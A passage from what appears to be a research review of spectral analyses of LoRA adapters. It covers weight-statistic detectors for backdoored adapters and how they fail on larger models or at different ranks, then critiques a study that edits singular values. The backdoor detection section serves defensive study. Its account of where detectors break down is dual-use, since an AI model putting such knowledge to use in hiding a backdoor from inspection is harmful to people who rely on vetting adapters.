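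*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) matched its clean and backdoored adapters more closely and got quite different results. Both kinds had the same base data, nominal rank (16) and number of training steps (200). For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the feature that best separated them was the standard deviation of the update sizes across the model's 196 adapted matrices, after adjusting for their dimensions. Measures of how far the top singular values dominate had AUCs of only 0.52 to 0.64, so Lelle rejects the idea that a backdoor appears as a dominant singular direction. This conclusion is slightly too strong, because the entropy of the singular values in the feed-forward matrices still had an AUC of 0.92.

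| Standard deviation of update sizes | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean and backdoored adapters | 4 and 30 | 4 and 19 |
| Range for clean adapters (× 10⁻⁴) | 1.024–1.052 | 0.578–0.632 |
| Range for backdoored adapters (× 10⁻⁴) | 1.062–1.119 | 0.573–0.642 |
| AUC | 1.000 | 0.645 |
| Average shift due to the backdoor, divided by the standard deviation among clean adapters | 4.2 | 0.26 |

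The perfect separation on the smaller model is unlikely to be luck. If the backdoor made no difference, all four clean adapters would score below all 30 backdoored ones on a given feature in only about one in 46,000 random orderings. The detection threshold is less reliable because it is the highest value among just four clean adapters. A fifth clean adapter would have a one-in-five chance of exceeding it and causing a false alarm.

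The method fails on the larger model because changing the seed can alter the measured value more than changing the level of poisoning does. Adapters with the same seed differed by at most 0.027 in the table's units across all levels of poisoning, while adapters with different seeds differed by up to 0.064 at a single level. None of the 19 features that Lelle tried had an AUC above 0.70 for this model. Comparing each backdoored adapter with a clean one from the same seed might recover the signal in an experiment, but people who download an adapter usually don't have the clean version.

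The threshold also depends on nominal rank. On the smaller model, the threshold for nominal rank 16 missed every backdoored adapter at nominal rank 8 and flagged every clean adapter at nominal rank 32.

Size was the weakest type of feature for Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues but the strongest for Lelle. A difference in base data between clean and backdoored adapters could explain this, but so could the different tasks, backdoors and choice of matrices. Repeating the first study with clean adapters matched to the backdoored ones in data and training steps would help settle it. Both studies show that backdoors can detectably change an adapter's weights, but the signature differs between them.

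### Classification and interpretation

A detector can be useful even if nobody knows why it works. A company that trains all its adapters the same way could measure a few dozen clean ones and investigate any new adapter that falls outside their range. This would be worth doing if it caught real problems with few false alarms.

The same success would be weak evidence about what a spectrum means. A classifier uses any difference between its two groups, which in these studies could include the seed, the text or the training length. To support a claim about objectives or backdoors, it must still work when those other differences are removed or changed. A simple first test for the detector trained on eight datasets would be to leave one dataset out of calibration and count how many clean adapters from that dataset it flags. The equivalent for Paul's classifier would be to hold out every adapter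 from one seed, which would first require training DPO adapters with several seeds.

### Are some singular directions harmful?

In *Spectral Surgery*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2026) changed the singular values of trained adapters and measured the effect on performance, which can provide stronger evidence than classification. They argue that training finds good directions but gives them the wrong strengths, so many of an adapter's components are neutral or harmful.

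They trained adapters of nominal rank 16 on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B and edited only the attention output and down-projection matrices, which left 1,024 singular values to adjust in the first model and 1,152 in the second. For each direction, they computed uᵀGv, where G is the gradient of the loss with respect to ΔW on 128 calibration examples. This measures how much the loss would change if that singular value changed slightly. Two of their methods strengthen the most sensitive directions and weaken the least sensitive ones, one with fixed cutoffs and the other gradually. A third uses the sign of the gradient, strengthening directions where this should lower the loss. All the methods keep the sum of the singular values constant by default.

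The study's best feature is its random control, which strengthens and weakens the same number of directions by the same factors as the fixed-cutoff method, but chooses the directions at random. The table gives scores in percent on math (GSM8K), coding (HumanEval), instruction following (IFEval) and commonsense questions (CSQA).

| Model and task | Unedited | Random | Gradual | Fixed cutoffs | Signed gradient |
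|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, GSM8K | 65.7 | 66.1 | 66.8 | 65.9 | 61.4 |
| Llama, HumanEval | 48.8 | 48.8 | 49.4 | 48.8 | 47.6 |
| Llama, IFEval | 30.5 | 30.6 | 31.2 | 32.1 | 22.3 |
| Llama, CSQA | 74.0 | 74.3 | 73.5 | 73.6 | 78.4 |
| Qwen, GSM8K | 81.5 | 81.0 | 80.2 | 80.5 | 81.6 |
| Qwen, HumanEval | 48.8 | 49.4 | 50.6 | 50.6 | 51.2 |
| Qwen, IFEval | 59.0 | 59.7 | 55.2 | 53.5 | 17.3 |
| Qwen, CSQA | 85.5 | 85.2 | 85.1 | 85.2 | 85.3 |

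Random editing beat the unedited adapter in five of eight cases, tied once and lost twice. Tian and colleagues suggest that this reveals "spectral brittleness", meaning that the trained singular values contain noise that even random changes can partly correct. But if random editing had no real effect, it would still win at least five of seven untied comparisons 23% of the time. Its average gain was only 0.16 points, and it never changed a score by more than 0.7 points, which suggests that the adapters are fairly robust to moderate changes in their singular values.

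Tian and colleagues' main result is that the best edit improved on the unedited adapter in seven of eight cases, but in one of those seven, Qwen on IFEval, only the random control helped. Choosing the best of several edits after seeing the scores also favors editing, since some edits would score higher by chance. If changes of up to 0.7 points count as noise, the three guided methods produced six gains and eight losses in 24 attempts. Three of the gains were on HumanEval, and the largest of these came from solving only four more of its 164 problems.

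The strongest evidence for the guided edits is from CSQA on Llama, where the signed-gradient method gained 4.4 points and random editing gained 0.3. The gain persisted when Tian and colleagues removed the constraint on the sum of the singular values or edited every type of matrix. Random perturbation is therefore a poor explanation for it. But the signed-gradient method is also a small amount of extra training, since it takes a gradient step on about a thousand numbers. The paper does not compare it with ordinary training on the same 128 examples that changes the adapter by the same amount. If such training gave a similar gain, the result would show that the adapter could still learn from more training, and we would not need to assume that it contained harmful directions.

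The same method reduced Qwen's score on IFEval from 59.0% to 17.3%. Tian and colleagues attribute this to a conflict between the calibration loss and the benchmark's strict format requirements. Their explanation is reasonable, and it implies that whether a direction is useful or harmful depends on the task. The drop is also good evidence that changing an adapter's singular values while keeping its directions fixed can greatly affect performance, even though random changes to those values had little effect.

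The claim that training finds good directions also relies on a comparison with chance. In adapters trained on general instructions, the leading output directions were far more similar from layer to layer than random subspaces were. However, these matrices all add to the same residual stream, and the gradient changes only gradually as it passes back through that stream. Adapters trained on shuffled labels might therefore have similar directions across layers too. Comparing them with adapters trained on the real labels would show how much of the similarity depends on the task.

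For the edits themselves, one random score per task gives a rough idea of the noise but no p-value. The 19 controls needed for p = 0.05 would take much less compute here than with shuffled labels, because each random edit must be evaluated but requires no retraining.
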